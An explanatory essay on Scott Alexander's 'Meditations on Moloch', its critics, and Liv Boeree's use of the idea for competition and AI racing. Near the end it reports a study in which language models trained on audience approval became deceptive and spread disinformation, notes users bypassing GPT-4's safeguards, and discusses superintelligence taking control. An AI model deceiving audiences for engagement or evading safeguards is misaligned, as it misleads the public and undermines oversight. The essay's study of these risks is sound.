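# Liv Boeree's Moloch and its source in Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch"

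## What does Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" argue?

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. Since 2014, people who write about game theory and the risks of artificial intelligence have used the name for the forces that push a group into an outcome none of its members wants. For example, countries keep arming when they would all prefer to disarm, and firms keep polluting water they would all like to be clean. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who now makes videos and podcasts on game theory and AI risk, has popularized this usage. She took it from an essay by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, and combined it with ideas from the thinker Daniel Schmachtenberger.

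*Meditations on Moloch* appeared on the blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. It is long and digressive, and quotes Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" throughout. In the second part of the poem, Moloch is a monster the size of a civilization, with armies for fingers and skyscraper windows for eyes. Many commentators take the monster to be capitalism, which Alexander thinks is a large part of it but does not quite fit. He reads Ginsberg's Moloch as the answer to the question of who keeps the system going if everyone hates it. He illustrates this with a borrowed joke in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another and that nobody wants it, and she replies, "Oh. Well, then stop."

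They cannot, and the essay tries to explain why. Alexander writes that nobody really believes a Carthaginian demon is at work. Picturing the system as an agent is useful because it shows how unlike an agent the system is. Nobody in it chose the result, so there is no villain to remove.

### The polluted lake

Alexander calls a situation a multipolar trap when many independent actors are each driven to a choice that leaves all of them worse off, and none can escape alone. He gives fourteen examples. The one that uses numbers is about fish farming, and he had first used it in an argument against libertarianism.

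A thousand companies each own one farm on the same lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month before losses from pollution. Each farm's waste pollutes the water and costs every farm on the lake, including its own, $1 a month. With all thousand farms polluting, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If all the owners install one, each makes $700 a month.

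Then an owner called Steve gets tired of paying and switches his filter off. If *k* farms have no working filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month, and each farm with one earns 700 − *k*. Switching off adds one more polluter, so the owner goes from 700 − *k* to 1,000 − (*k* + 1) and gains $299, however many neighbours are filtering. It also costs each of the thousand farms $1 a month while saving one farm $300, which makes the group $700 a month poorer.

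| Farms without a filter (*k*) | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit of the whole lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

Once 300 farms have switched off their filters, the polluters earn no more than they did when everyone filtered, and after that they earn less. When 400 farms are polluting, Steve earns only $600 and proposes a pact to the other owners. Everyone signs except Mike, who then makes $999 while the rest make $699, and other owners start switching off their filters again. Once every farm is polluting, no owner can afford to reverse this alone, because anyone who turns a filter on while the other 999 farms pollute loses $299 a month.

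This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, in which defecting means polluting. In the standard two-player version, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

### The country of electric shocks

Alexander describes an imaginary country with two rules. Every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. And if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Everyone hates the arrangement, but it lasts because each citizen expects the others to enforce it.

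The lake and the country both fit the definition in the entry *Moloch* (2023) on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of the essay has taken place. There, Moloch is a bad Nash equilibrium, meaning a state that is bad for everyone and that nobody can improve on by changing only their own conduct. The two examples differ in whether the problem would return if everybody changed at once. If the whole country gave up both the shocks and the killing, nobody would have any reason to start again, but if all thousand owners turned their filters on, each could then make an extra $299 a month by turning their own off.

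So the citizens need only a signal to stop that everyone trusts, and that everyone knows the others trust. The owners on the lake need different payoffs, such as a fine of more than $299 a month for polluting and somebody to collect it. Both cases are coordination failures, in which a group misses an outcome that all its members prefer because they cannot make a joint choice, like the citizens, or can easily make one but cannot enforce it, like the owners.

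*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post by Artir on the blog Nintil, disputes the shock country example on this point. Artir imagines someone telling their family at dinner that the system is nonsense. Because relatives don't expect to be killed by each other, the dissent becomes common knowledge in the household, then spreads from friend to friend until the rules lapse. This is plausible up to a point, but speaking against the rules is itself a capital offence, so the first speaker and everyone who passes the message on must be nearly certain of all their listeners.

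### One sacrifice after another

Alexander argues that all his examples involve the same kind of trade. People are competing for something, and they get a chance to gain an edge by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance get ahead, and the rest must follow or lose their place. Once everyone has followed, nobody has an edge, and they have all lost what they gave up. Then another chance arises. "Race to the bottom" usually means governments undercutting each other's taxes and regulations to attract business, but Alexander thinks the phrase describes all his examples.

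His starkest case is an island of rats that at first have plenty to eat and spend their time making art. They breed until the island can feed no more of them. A sect that gives up art to scrounge for food then loses slightly fewer members each generation than the rest, and eventually no rat makes art. Similarly, the owner of a garment sweatshop might like to pay better wages, but his prices would rise and cheaper rivals would ruin him.

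The rats can lose their art without any of them choosing to give it up, because the artists leave fewer descendants. In the lake story, by contrast, pollution spreads because Steve's neighbours see his profits and choose to copy him. Jonah Wilberg, in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2025), complains that the essay never makes clear what Moloch is, and proposes to model it with evolutionary game theory, where strategies spread by out-reproducing their rivals. That model fits the rat story well but doesn't fit the shock country at all.

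Four of the fourteen examples are milder. In education, science, corporate subsidies and the US Congress, Alexander says, competition is too weak to reduce anyone to subsistence, but there is waste that nobody inside the system can stop. Scientists might all prefer their field to use stricter statistics, but a scientist who adopts them alone will publish fewer striking results.

### What slows the process, and what technology does to it

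Since people still make art, something must be holding the process back, and Alexander names four such restraints. One is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first creatures to reach it have plenty to eat until others arrive and multiply. He thinks humanity is in a similar period of plenty now, which he calls the "dream time", a term from the economist Robin Hanson. Another restraint is physical limits. A slave-owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, and a sect trying to outbreed everyone else must still wait nine months for each baby.

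The restraint Alexander calls utility maximization is subtler. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia competes by selling coffee that Americans want to drink and offering jobs that Ethiopians are willing to take, so the competition serves both groups. But the link between competition and their welfare is fragile. Competition stops protecting customers' health if the growers find a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers who don't know about it, and it stops protecting workers if somebody invents a robot that picks coffee.

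That leaves coordination, the only one of the four that Alexander regards as a good reason for hope. He reduces it to agreements plus a way of enforcing them. Governments have both, and so does a class of students who shun cheats. But governments and schools consist of people competing for votes, jobs and status, who fall into traps of their own. In theory, an absolute monarch would escape this by having nothing left to compete for. Alexander takes the idea seriously, but then recalls what unchecked rulers have been like. More central control reduces the number of traps but increases the risk of a Stalin. Even in theory, monarchs would not fully escape competition, because they face other monarchs, as Artir notes on Nintil.

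Alexander predicts that technology will make these traps worse. A trap opens when someone finds a new way to gain a competitive advantage by sacrificing something people value, and new technology supplies new ways to do this. It also weakens the restraints on these traps. Machines don't need sleep, for example, and minds that could copy themselves like software would multiply until they had used up any surplus. Once robots do every job better and more cheaply than people, firms will have no use for humans as workers or, without wages to spend, as customers. The internet may make coordination easier, but Alexander expects coordination to fail against anything stronger than all of humanity combined. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be that strong more or less by definition.

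Alexander sees two likely endings. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky fears that a superintelligence will turn everything into some arbitrary product, such as paper clips. Hanson expects software copies of human minds to compete and edit themselves until only what helps them compete is left. They might lose even consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Alexander was reading at the time, describes a rich and intricate society with nobody in it to enjoy it, "a Disneyland with no children".

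Alexander argues that a single community cannot opt out of competition, because if it bans dangerous research and restrains its markets, outsiders who accept no such limits will overtake it. He concludes that only a Gardener can protect human values, by which he means a power guided by those values and strong enough to stop destructive competition everywhere. His candidate is a superintelligence. A machine that can design a smarter machine, which in turn designs a smarter one, might get so far ahead so quickly that it could permanently suppress every rival. His hope depends on there being only one such machine. If several advanced together, he writes, "we would be super-doomed".

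### How competitive is the world?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the essay five years later in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), which compares each of Alexander's fourteen traps with what usually happens. He writes that poisons don't regularly turn up in coffee, few capitalists pay only the minimum wage, and local governments frequently pass rules that businesses dislike. He thinks people who despair after reading Alexander's essay are picturing competition as close to perfect.

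His sequel, *Perfect Competition* (2019), lists the many conditions that would require, including many buyers and sellers, identical goods, free entry and exit, full information and no transport costs. Under those conditions, the price falls to the cost of making one more unit, and a producer has nothing left to spend on any other value. Mowshowitz accepts that such competition would destroy everything except the thing competed for. Since plenty of value remains, he infers that competition must be imperfect. He allows that a few markets are worse than perfect competition for those in them, such as ride-hailing, where firms paid to enter and cannot leave cheaply.

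In *Imperfect Competition*, Mowshowitz (2019) searches for an example of near-perfect competition, gets a farmers' market as the top result, and shows how poorly it fits. The cider differs from batch to batch, farmers grow things because they like them, and customers pay extra to buy from someone they know. Even identical packets of butter cost him $3.19 in one New York supermarket and about $4.49 in another nearby. A reader, Brendan Long, objected that Mowshowitz was confusing value with monopoly profit. Long argued that if competition drives the price of food down to cost, people still get the food. That seems right for ordinary markets, because the customer gains what the producer loses. It is less comforting where the producers are the only customers, as on the rats' island.

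Mowshowitz's criticism seriously weakens the rats and the sweatshop as descriptions of the present, but it barely affects the lake example. The fish farmers are not close to ruin, since a farm with a filter stays profitable until 700 others have turned theirs off. Their problem comes from sharing the water, which can happen even in a very imperfect market.

### How selfish are people?

Writing on Nintil, Artir mainly objects that Alexander assumes people are entirely selfish. Artir argues that niceness would win if people were 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. Most real dilemmas repeat, which gives people a reason to cooperate, and actual prisoners often cooperated in an experiment by Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange that Artir cites. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards similarly ask whether the essay ignores Joseph Henrich's and Robert Frank's work on how culture and emotion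 support cooperation.

Artir surely did not mean the 5 percent as an exact figure, but it is too low to keep the filters on in the lake example. Switching off a filter gains an owner $299 and costs the other 999 owners $999 in total, so an owner would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents to leave it on out of kindness. Kindness also helps only where people are free to act on it. Alexander's garment-maker may be kind and have kind rivals, but one unkind rival is enough to undercut them all.

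Artir's own remedy for the lake, which does not depend on kindness, is a contract that binds nobody until all thousand owners have signed. A court then fines anyone who switches off their filter. Refusing to sign no longer earns Mike his $999, because there is no pact without his signature and he gets nothing. He could still hold out for a bribe. If each of the others paid him *P* dollars, he would have 700 + 999*P* and they would each have 700 − *P*, so the lake would still make $700,000 in all. How much he could extract would depend on whether he had a right to pollute in the first place. The remedy works on paper, but it relies on an agreement and a court to enforce it, which is what Alexander means by coordination. The remaining disagreement is about how much government that takes.

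Economists have long given a related answer on real fisheries. A post on Econlib treats overfishing as nearly a textbook case for the economics of Ronald Coase, who studied how people bargain once it is clear who owns what. People take too many fish from the open sea because nobody owns them. Possible solutions are fish farming and a fixed total catch, divided into quotas that fishermen can trade. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, also blames overfishing on missing property rights and denies that markets have failed. Fish farming wouldn't help on Alexander's lake, where the owners already have their fish and lack only a right to clean water. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, described the same problem in the sea, where water connects every farm and a disease outbreak on one can spread through the industry. Tradable permits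 for waste would suit the lake better, provided someone sets the total and enforces it.

Someone other than the state can end such a trap. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected cases of fishers, herders and irrigators who had managed shared resources for generations under their own rules, using monitors and penalties that rose for repeat offenders. A reader commenting on Nintil cited the fishery of Port Lameron Harbour, where local fishers treat eleven miles of coast as theirs and defend it against outsiders, and remarked that this is coercion too. Such cases are strong evidence against the idea that only an outside ruler can end a trap. But most come from groups whose members could watch one another and keep strangers out, which is much harder for rival states.

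### Will the restraints last?

Alexander can accept nearly all of this. Imperfect markets, decent people, courts and village rules are restraints, and he agrees that restraints exist. He argues that they may not survive much more technology. Mowshowitz concedes that everyday resistance to bad incentives would not hold against an artificial general intelligence. Artir also leaves copied minds and a hostile superintelligence as unsolved problems, and says only that people are mostly safe until those arrive.

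Hanson does dispute the long-run claim that competition will destroy all value. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, and creatures with brains for at least half a billion, without coming close to doing so. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives plankton as a small-scale example in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025). He says they compete as harshly as anything alive, in water that is much the same everywhere, yet they are enormously varied where one might expect a single winning type. But life's long record includes no creature that could copy itself in seconds or rewrite its own wants. Variety among plankton is also weak evidence that art or love would survive competition, and Millidge grants that one can hardly expect plankton to have values.

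Hanson also argues that one can fear Alexander's AI god as easily as one can fear competition, and this point is harder to answer. Alexander says that the first machine to pull ahead might be a good one, and that people should work to make it so, but he gives no reason to expect it. A Gardener would be a monarch with no rivals, and it could turn out to be a Stalin.

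## What did Boeree take from Alexander, and what from Daniel Schmachtenberger?

Boeree studied physics and astrophysics at the University of Manchester and took up poker around 2005, as Eric Topol recounts on his podcast Ground Truths. She was Female Player of the Year three times in a row, retired from poker in 2019, and now mainly explains catastrophic risks to the public.

Boeree described her sources most fully in August 2022, in a long conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. She began her history of Moloch in ancient Carthage, where a cult supposedly sacrificed children in return for victory in war. She continued with the 1927 film *Metropolis*, whose hero goes underground, finds the machine that keeps a splendid city running, and has a vision of it as Moloch consuming the workers. She then turned to Ginsberg's "Howl", which she placed in the 1960s although it appeared in 1956,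 and to Alexander. She said *Meditations on Moloch* might be her favourite piece of writing of all time.

Boeree took Alexander's central idea unchanged, that competitors sacrifice something they value for an edge that nobody keeps. In Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she said that he was the first to describe Moloch in terms of game theory, and she explained it with his example of fish farmers and their filters. She also said that she had "rebranded" the multipolar trap as the "Moloch trap".

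She also follows Alexander on remedies, though she doesn't always credit him. Alexander writes that the way out of a trap is obvious from a god's-eye view but nobody inside can take it, and Boeree told Fridman much the same. She shares his worry that a ruler strong enough to force everyone to coordinate could turn out to be a Stalin. Her additions are mostly examples, such as a stadium crowd where the front row stands to see better and everyone behind has to stand too.

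### One generator function or three?

Boeree told Fridman that Moloch is more or less "the generator function" of existential risk, and credited the phrase to Schmachtenberger. He uses it to mean an underlying process that produces many different catastrophic risks. If people prevent one war or one engineered pandemic but leave the process running, it will produce another disaster.

Schmachtenberger named two such processes in *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a short post on his website, Civilization Emerging. What Is Emerging's *Rise of the Emergentsia 2* dates the post to June 2018 and sums up the two processes as rivalry and fragility.

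Schmachtenberger calls a game rivalrous when a person, firm or country can get ahead at the expense of outsiders or of shared resources. He explained the danger of such games to Jim Rutt, a former technology executive, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*. Predators and prey are rivals too, but neither gets far ahead of the other. If lions become slightly faster, they eat the slower gazelles. The faster gazelles survive and breed, so the next generation is faster as well.

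Technology broke this balance, because people can invent a bigger fishing net much sooner than fish can evolve a way to escape it. It also made people far more unequal in power than lions are. The strongest lion may be twice as strong as a typical one, but Schmachtenberger reckons that a president's capacity to kill is billions or trillions of times an ordinary citizen's. When one group gains such a power, its rivals copy and improve it. He concludes that people must find ways of living without rivalry, because they cannot uninvent the technology.

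Fragility is a different problem. A burnt forest grows back and a cut heals, but a damaged laptop stays damaged. As people replace forests with houses and factories, they come to depend on a worldwide network of things that don't repair themselves.

By the time he spoke to Rutt, Schmachtenberger had added a third generator function, which is that breaking things is easier than building them and that people who solve a narrowly defined problem tend to cause a larger one elsewhere. The plough relieved local famines but contributed to the spread of deserts, and the internal combustion engine rid cities of horse dung but brought climate change and wars over oil. He says that checking a new technology for every long-term harm is "NP hard" compared with inventing it. Computer scientists use that term for problems that no known method can solve efficiently once they get large. He doesn't define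 a problem precisely enough for the term to apply, so it is best read as "very much harder".

Moloch covers rivalry well, but only part of fragility and little of the third process. Competition pushes farmers to exhaust their soil, but a world government with no rivals could still plant a single variety of wheat everywhere and lose the whole crop to one disease. Similarly, whoever invented the plough need not have been competing with anyone. Boeree tells Fridman that Moloch does not drive every existential risk, but her exception is an asteroid, and Schmachtenberger had already limited his account to risks that humans cause.

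Boeree could find some support in Schmachtenberger's 2018 post, which traces both of its generator functions to a common root. He argues that science has given people great power over causes but that they have no equally good theory of how to choose, so they fall back on game theory, and acting on it produces both rivalry and fragility. If he is right, one name for the whole is reasonable. But his list of generator functions is hardly settled. He presented it as complete when it had two items and again when it had three, and he told Rutt that the proof would take longer than they had.

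Rutt suggested a less drastic answer to Schmachtenberger. Governments could keep money out of politics and make polluters pay, for instance with a carbon tax that rises from $50 to $200 a ton over 15 years, and put a matching tariff on goods from countries that refuse to join. Schmachtenberger called such a solution "formally impossible". He argued that countries that ignored the tax would trade with one another and grow faster, voters elsewhere would demand its repeal, and the industries that lost money would fund the campaign for repeal.

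These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't show that success is impossible, and Boeree has not accepted his conclusion. She told Hear This Idea that regulation has "certainly helped", and cited the Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to ban the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. She also hasn't taken up his suggestion to Rutt that a society without destructive rivalry may have to give up private property. She told Fridman that capitalism, like technology, had done many wonderful things.

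### Complex and complicated systems

In the same conversation, Boeree credits Schmachtenberger with the distinction between complicated and complex systems. A complicated system can be taken apart, understood piece by piece and put back together. A complex system cannot be reassembled once it is taken apart, because what matters is how its parts interact. Schmachtenberger's own example, which he gave to Rutt, was a tree, which is complex. Cutting it into planks produces something simple, and the planks can be used to build a house, which is complicated. He thinks people know how to build only complicated things. Schmachtenberger did not originate the distinction, which was already common in complexity science, a field Rutt had spent years studying at the Santa Fe Institute.

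He uses it to explain why civilizations break down, while she uses it to explain what is worth protecting. She told Fridman that an old tree is beautiful because nobody can reduce it to the sweetness of its fruit or the price of its timber, and that social media reduce people by ranking them on likes and followers. On Hear This Idea she extended this to AI, saying that if a misaligned machine filled the universe with paper clips, the result would be a victory for boredom, since almost all complexity would be gone. This is close to Alexander's fear of a rich society with nobody left to enjoy it, but not identical, because a world could be extremely complex and still contain no one for whom anything mattered.

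### Is technology neutral?

Boeree told Fridman that she used to believe technology was neutral and that only its users made it good or bad, but she now finds this naive. Social media affects how people form groups, and the groups affect which ideas spread, so a technology that nobody chose for its values ends up shaping people's values. She calls this Moloch and wants the order reversed, so that people first decide which values keep a society happy and safe, then work out what social arrangements would support them, and only then design the technology.

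She does not credit this argument to anyone, but it probably comes partly from Schmachtenberger's circle. He is a founding member of the Consilience Project, a research group concerned with public understanding of global risks. In 2022 the group published an essay titled *Technology Is Not Values Neutral*, and Boeree's wording is nearly the same. Her remedy also fits his complaint that people have acquired enormous power without a theory of choice to guide it.

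Schmachtenberger has another argument for a similar conclusion. In a 2023 talk quoted on organism.earth's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, he says that a technology becomes compulsory once it gives its users a competitive advantage, because those who go without it lose. This argument is much closer to Alexander's Moloch than Boeree's is, because Alexander's traps require competitors, whereas a single firm with no rivals could still change a culture through the technology it supplied.

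### The economy as a misaligned superintelligence

Boeree and Schmachtenberger discussed Moloch in March 2023 in *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism*, the first episode of her Win-Win Podcast. Boeree supplied the framework, defining Moloch as the god of negative-sum games, which are contests whose total losses exceed their total gains. Schmachtenberger added the idea of the "metacrisis", his name for a growing number of global risks that make one another worse. He argued that trade and economic growth since 1945 have helped prevent another world war, but have also made every country dependent on fragile supply chains and damaged the natural world.

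Schmachtenberger then argued that the global economy is already a misaligned superintelligence. It turns labour, ideas and natural resources into capital, much as the machine in Bostrom's thought experiment turns everything into paper clips. It uses the intelligence of billions of people, who respond to prices and profits without anyone being in charge, and it pursues one narrow measure of success at the expense of everything the measure leaves out. AI would speed this up long before it matched human abilities in general, because it can improve almost any other technology for anyone with a reason to use it. He saw two likely outcomes, catastrophe or oppressive surveillance, and called for a third in which institutions could control dangerous technology while remaining under control themselves.

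Boeree later made a more modest version of the argument about individual companies. She told Hear This Idea that a corporation's main goal is profit for its shareholders, and that it does harm wherever profit and the public good diverge. AI will make it better at pursuing that goal. Her clearest example is a meth dealer with an AI that is good at selling meth.

The show notes for that episode quote the writer Gwern, who points out that corporations are much less intelligent than the sum of their employees. Natural selection also acts on them only weakly, because a successful company cannot reliably copy itself. This objection weakens the case for treating a company as a superintelligence more than it weakens Schmachtenberger's claim, which is about the whole economy. A market can coordinate millions of people, more than any single firm could manage.

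His claim has a different weakness. An oil company and a solar company both seek profit, but each may profit from the other's failure, and nothing in the economy plans for both of them. Schmachtenberger's comparison makes it easy to forget Alexander's point that the system is not an agent, though Schmachtenberger also says that nobody is in control. The argument is useful even without calling the economy intelligent, because if markets don't account for some harms, tools that make markets more effective will tend to increase those harms unless somebody puts a price on them or forbids them.

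### Where Game B comes in

Game B is a loose movement to design a new kind of civilization. Its members call the present one Game A and think it is built on win-lose rivalry and heading for collapse. Rutt and the entrepreneur Jordan Hall told the movement's story in Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*. In 2012 Rutt circulated a 64-page paper on what was wrong with society, and eight or nine people met in Staunton, Virginia, to discuss what to do about it. They founded the Emancipation Party, which called for a basic income and a new monetary system. They soon decided that no party could change enough, and turned to redesigning society as a whole. The group then fell out. Rutt found it ironic that people planning a new civilization could not hold together a community of at most a hundred. He told them to scatter like spores and grow again when conditions were better.

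The GameB movement has never settled on a detailed plan. An online course, *A Journey to GameB*, describes a society that would be self-organized, decentralized, built from networks, and able to adapt and last for centuries. Small experimental communities would come first, followed by a self-governing population of a few million around 2045 and one of hundreds of millions around 2090. The course calls these dates extremely crude.

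Schmachtenberger developed Game B's ideas with Hall and the philosopher Forrest Landry after the first group broke up, according to Denizen's host, Jenny Stefanotti, but he did not found it. He told Rutt that nobody had yet specified the new system adequately, and that it needed a proper blueprint before anyone could plan the transition.

Boeree credits Schmachtenberger by name when she explains the source of her Moloch, but she does not mention Game B. Some of Game B's vocabulary still resembles hers. The movement's wiki contrasts a "win-win" civilization with the present "win-lose" one, and Boeree later invented a character called WinWin as Moloch's opposite. She also told Fridman that Moloch poses as a god of win-lose but is really a god of lose-lose. Schmachtenberger had told the podcast Future Thinkers, apparently in 2018, that winning at win-lose games now makes everyone lose. Boeree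 may have got this language from him, from the wider circle or from ordinary game theory, where "win-win" is a common phrase.

### Are her two sources independent?

The two influences are probably not entirely separate. Schmachtenberger often speaks of multipolar traps, a term that seems to come from Alexander. *Multipolar Trap*, an entry on the Second Renaissance forum, tentatively traces it to *Meditations on Moloch*. *Moloch*, a 2023 article on the website What Is Emerging, follows the name "Moloch" from Ginsberg through Alexander to Schmachtenberger and Hall.

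Schmachtenberger did not mention Alexander when he defined the term for Rutt, but his example was nearly the same as Alexander's lake. A business saves money by polluting the water, and its competitors copy it until the fish are dead and everyone is poorer. Schmachtenberger probably borrowed this from Alexander, though polluted water is such a common example in economics that he could easily have found it elsewhere.

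If Schmachtenberger borrowed the idea of multipolar traps from Alexander, then Boeree received the same idea from both men, and their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. Schmachtenberger separately contributes the account of fragile systems and narrow solutions, which is the part that fits least well under the name Moloch.

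## How did Boeree spread the idea and apply it to AI?

Boeree was worried about AI well before she made videos about Moloch. In 2014 she and three other poker players founded Raising for Effective Giving, which asked people in poker to donate to highly cost-effective charities. Its causes included AI safety, deworming and the welfare of farm animals, as Boeree recalls in *About Me*. But her first video on Moloch was about the filters that improve people's faces on Instagram, because she "wanted to start off small", as she explained in *Liv Boeree*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast.

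### Beauty filters

*Moloch: The Beauty Wars* came out around 2021, and certainly before August 2022, when Boeree discussed it with Fridman. It describes people who want to become famous on Instagram. Attractive pictures get more likes, and likes bring followers. The first people to use a filter gain because their photos stand out among unfiltered ones. Their rivals now look plainer by comparison, so the rivals start using filters too. Once nearly everyone uses them, a filter only restores its user's original standing, and anyone who stops using one falls behind.

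In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), Boeree says that she would upload a photo she liked, apply a filter, and then no longer like the original. She thinks most women would say that filters make them feel worse about themselves, and would have refused them if they had foreseen the outcome. She offers no survey to support this.

Boeree points out in her TED talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, that filters bring the platforms more engagement and advertising revenue. Instagram therefore benefits from a contest whose rules it sets, whereas nobody profits from Alexander's lake once all the farms are polluting. Instagram could reply that it has to compete with other apps that offer filters, which would mean it is caught in a larger trap itself. Users can also leave the contest more easily than the fish farmers can. Boeree left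 by giving up on growing her Instagram following, though someone who makes a living from Instagram would lose income by doing the same.

### The stadium

Boeree's other favourite illustration is a stadium crowd in which a few people near the front stand up to get a better view. Those behind them would rather not block anyone, but they can no longer see sitting down, so they stand too. In Topol's interview *Liv Boeree*, she says that nobody now has a much better view than before and they all have to stand for the rest of the show. She told Fridman that only someone coordinating from above could get them to sit down again.

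The example is easy to grasp, but it differs from the lake in two ways. The people in the front row, who stood up first, keep their better view however many others copy them, because nobody is in front of them. The crowd could also sit down without a general agreement. If everyone else stood only because of the people in front, an usher could make the front row sit, and then the second row could see from their seats again, then the third, and so on to the back.

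AI companies are in a harder position. If the leading company stops, the companies behind it have no reason to stop too and a strong incentive to overtake it.

### The media

When she spoke to Fridman, Boeree was making a second video, then called *The Attention Wars*, which she released as *Moloch: The Media Wars*. In it, she argues that more competition between news outlets has produced clickbait rather than better journalism. The internet lets anyone publish, so a newspaper now competes for attention with millions of people. Posts spread when readers comment on them or share them, and angry readers do this most. An outlet that enrages its readers therefore gains an audience, editors elsewhere copy its methods to keep theirs, and the public ends up trusting none of them.

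Boeree told Fridman that studies support the point about anger, and that frightened or disgusted people tend to turn away instead of sharing. But in her TED talk she lists fear alongside anger as an emotion that makes headlines spread. These statements are hard to reconcile, but her argument works if even one emotion both attracts attention and damages judgement.

Boeree does not think the founders of social media companies intended any of this. She wishes they had simulated the effects of their algorithms on society before launching them, but grants that a new company has to please investors and pay its bills.

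Most of the people harmed in this example are readers, who are not competing with anyone. They are more like people living downstream of Alexander's lake than its fish farmers. An agreement among editors might therefore make the editors' lives easier without better informing the public.

Batu El and James Zou tested a similar mechanism on language models in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models on what the audiences preferred. The models became more persuasive but less honest, even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

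| Task | Gain from training | Harm that came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Posting on social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative increases, so the largest may start from a small base, and real audiences may be harder to fool than simulated ones. Still, the result supports Boeree's claim that competing for attention rewards dishonesty, even when nobody asks for dishonesty. It does not show a complete trap, in which every competitor trains the same way and the advantage disappears.

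### The TED talk

Boeree spoke at a TED conference on AI in October 2023, and the video of her talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (2023), was released on 9 November. She begins with filters and news, moves on to plastic pollution, deforestation and greenhouse gases, and retells the legend of Moloch's cult. She then argues that the same thing is happening in AI, where companies are racing one another for computing power, funding and talented staff, and sacrificing safety to go faster.

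She asks her audience to imagine a chief executive who believes their team could build powerful AI safely. If the team takes its time, a less careful company may release its system first. So the executive speeds up, and careful leaders end up behaving much like reckless ones. She told Topol that "the slow boring stuff", such as safety checks and testing, suffers. Investors add to the pressure. Many AI companies have benevolent missions, but she thinks most put their investors' short-term demands first.

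Every new competitor makes the problem worse. Boeree told Clearer Thinking that Google DeepMind had no competitors in the race until OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted to make AI development safer, so worry about the race has itself added competitors.

Boeree also blames the attitude of some leaders. In the talk, she quotes an unnamed chief executive who wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Topol identifies him as Satya Nadella of Microsoft, talking about Google. The remark reminded Boeree of how she felt playing poker in her early twenties. She thinks such ruthlessness is useful in poker, where everyone has chosen to play and the game does little harm to outsiders. It alarms her in people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task.

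Her argument depends on how hard it is to make AI do what people want. She told Topol that if this were trivially easy, she would welcome more competition, because it would bring the benefits sooner. If it is hard, competition mainly gives companies less time to get it right. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng worry much less than she does about losing control of AI. Boeree hopes they are right but has not found their arguments compelling, and thinks that with so much at stake, developers should have to prove their systems safe.

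As evidence of the difficulty, she cited GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for six months before release. Within three days of its release, users were finding ways around its safeguards. This is good evidence that testing misses things, but it hardly shows that competition cuts testing short, since OpenAI waited six months. Boeree added that the trouble reached the front page of the New York Times. She was probably thinking of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and declared its love to one of the paper's reporters. Microsoft launched it in February 2023 to challenge Google, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. The Bing launch suits her argument better, because it prompted Nadella's remark about dancing.

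### Can leaders refuse to race?

At the end of the talk, Boeree says she thinks sensible regulation may help, but that the people running the companies have the most influence. She asks them to admit how dangerous their technology and incentives are, and to be willing to sacrifice some of their success for the common good. She says they could turn the contest into a race to the top by competing to have the strictest security criteria or do the most alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. As evidence that people can escape such traps, she cites the rescue of the ozone layer and the reduction of nuclear weapons. But both depended on treaties between governments, so they are weak support for relying on company leaders.

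Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, and asked for feedback. One reader, who works on alignment, game theory and cooperative AI, approved of nearly all of it but found this part speculative, because a leader who refused to race might get fired. The reader suspected that leaders' willingness matters less than what they are able to do and what they would lose by doing it. On this view, the task is to make it possible for companies to compete on safety without losing too much, and telling them to do so may achieve nothing.

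Boeree's own analysis supports this objection. She told Topol that even "perfectly enlightened" leaders would face the same dilemma, and if so, better leaders cannot be enough. She had given a fuller answer on Clearer Thinking, in an episode released a week before the TED video. Discussing drugs in sport, she agreed that cheating must carry penalties, and added that competitors need good information about one another and some way to coordinate, such as a governing body.

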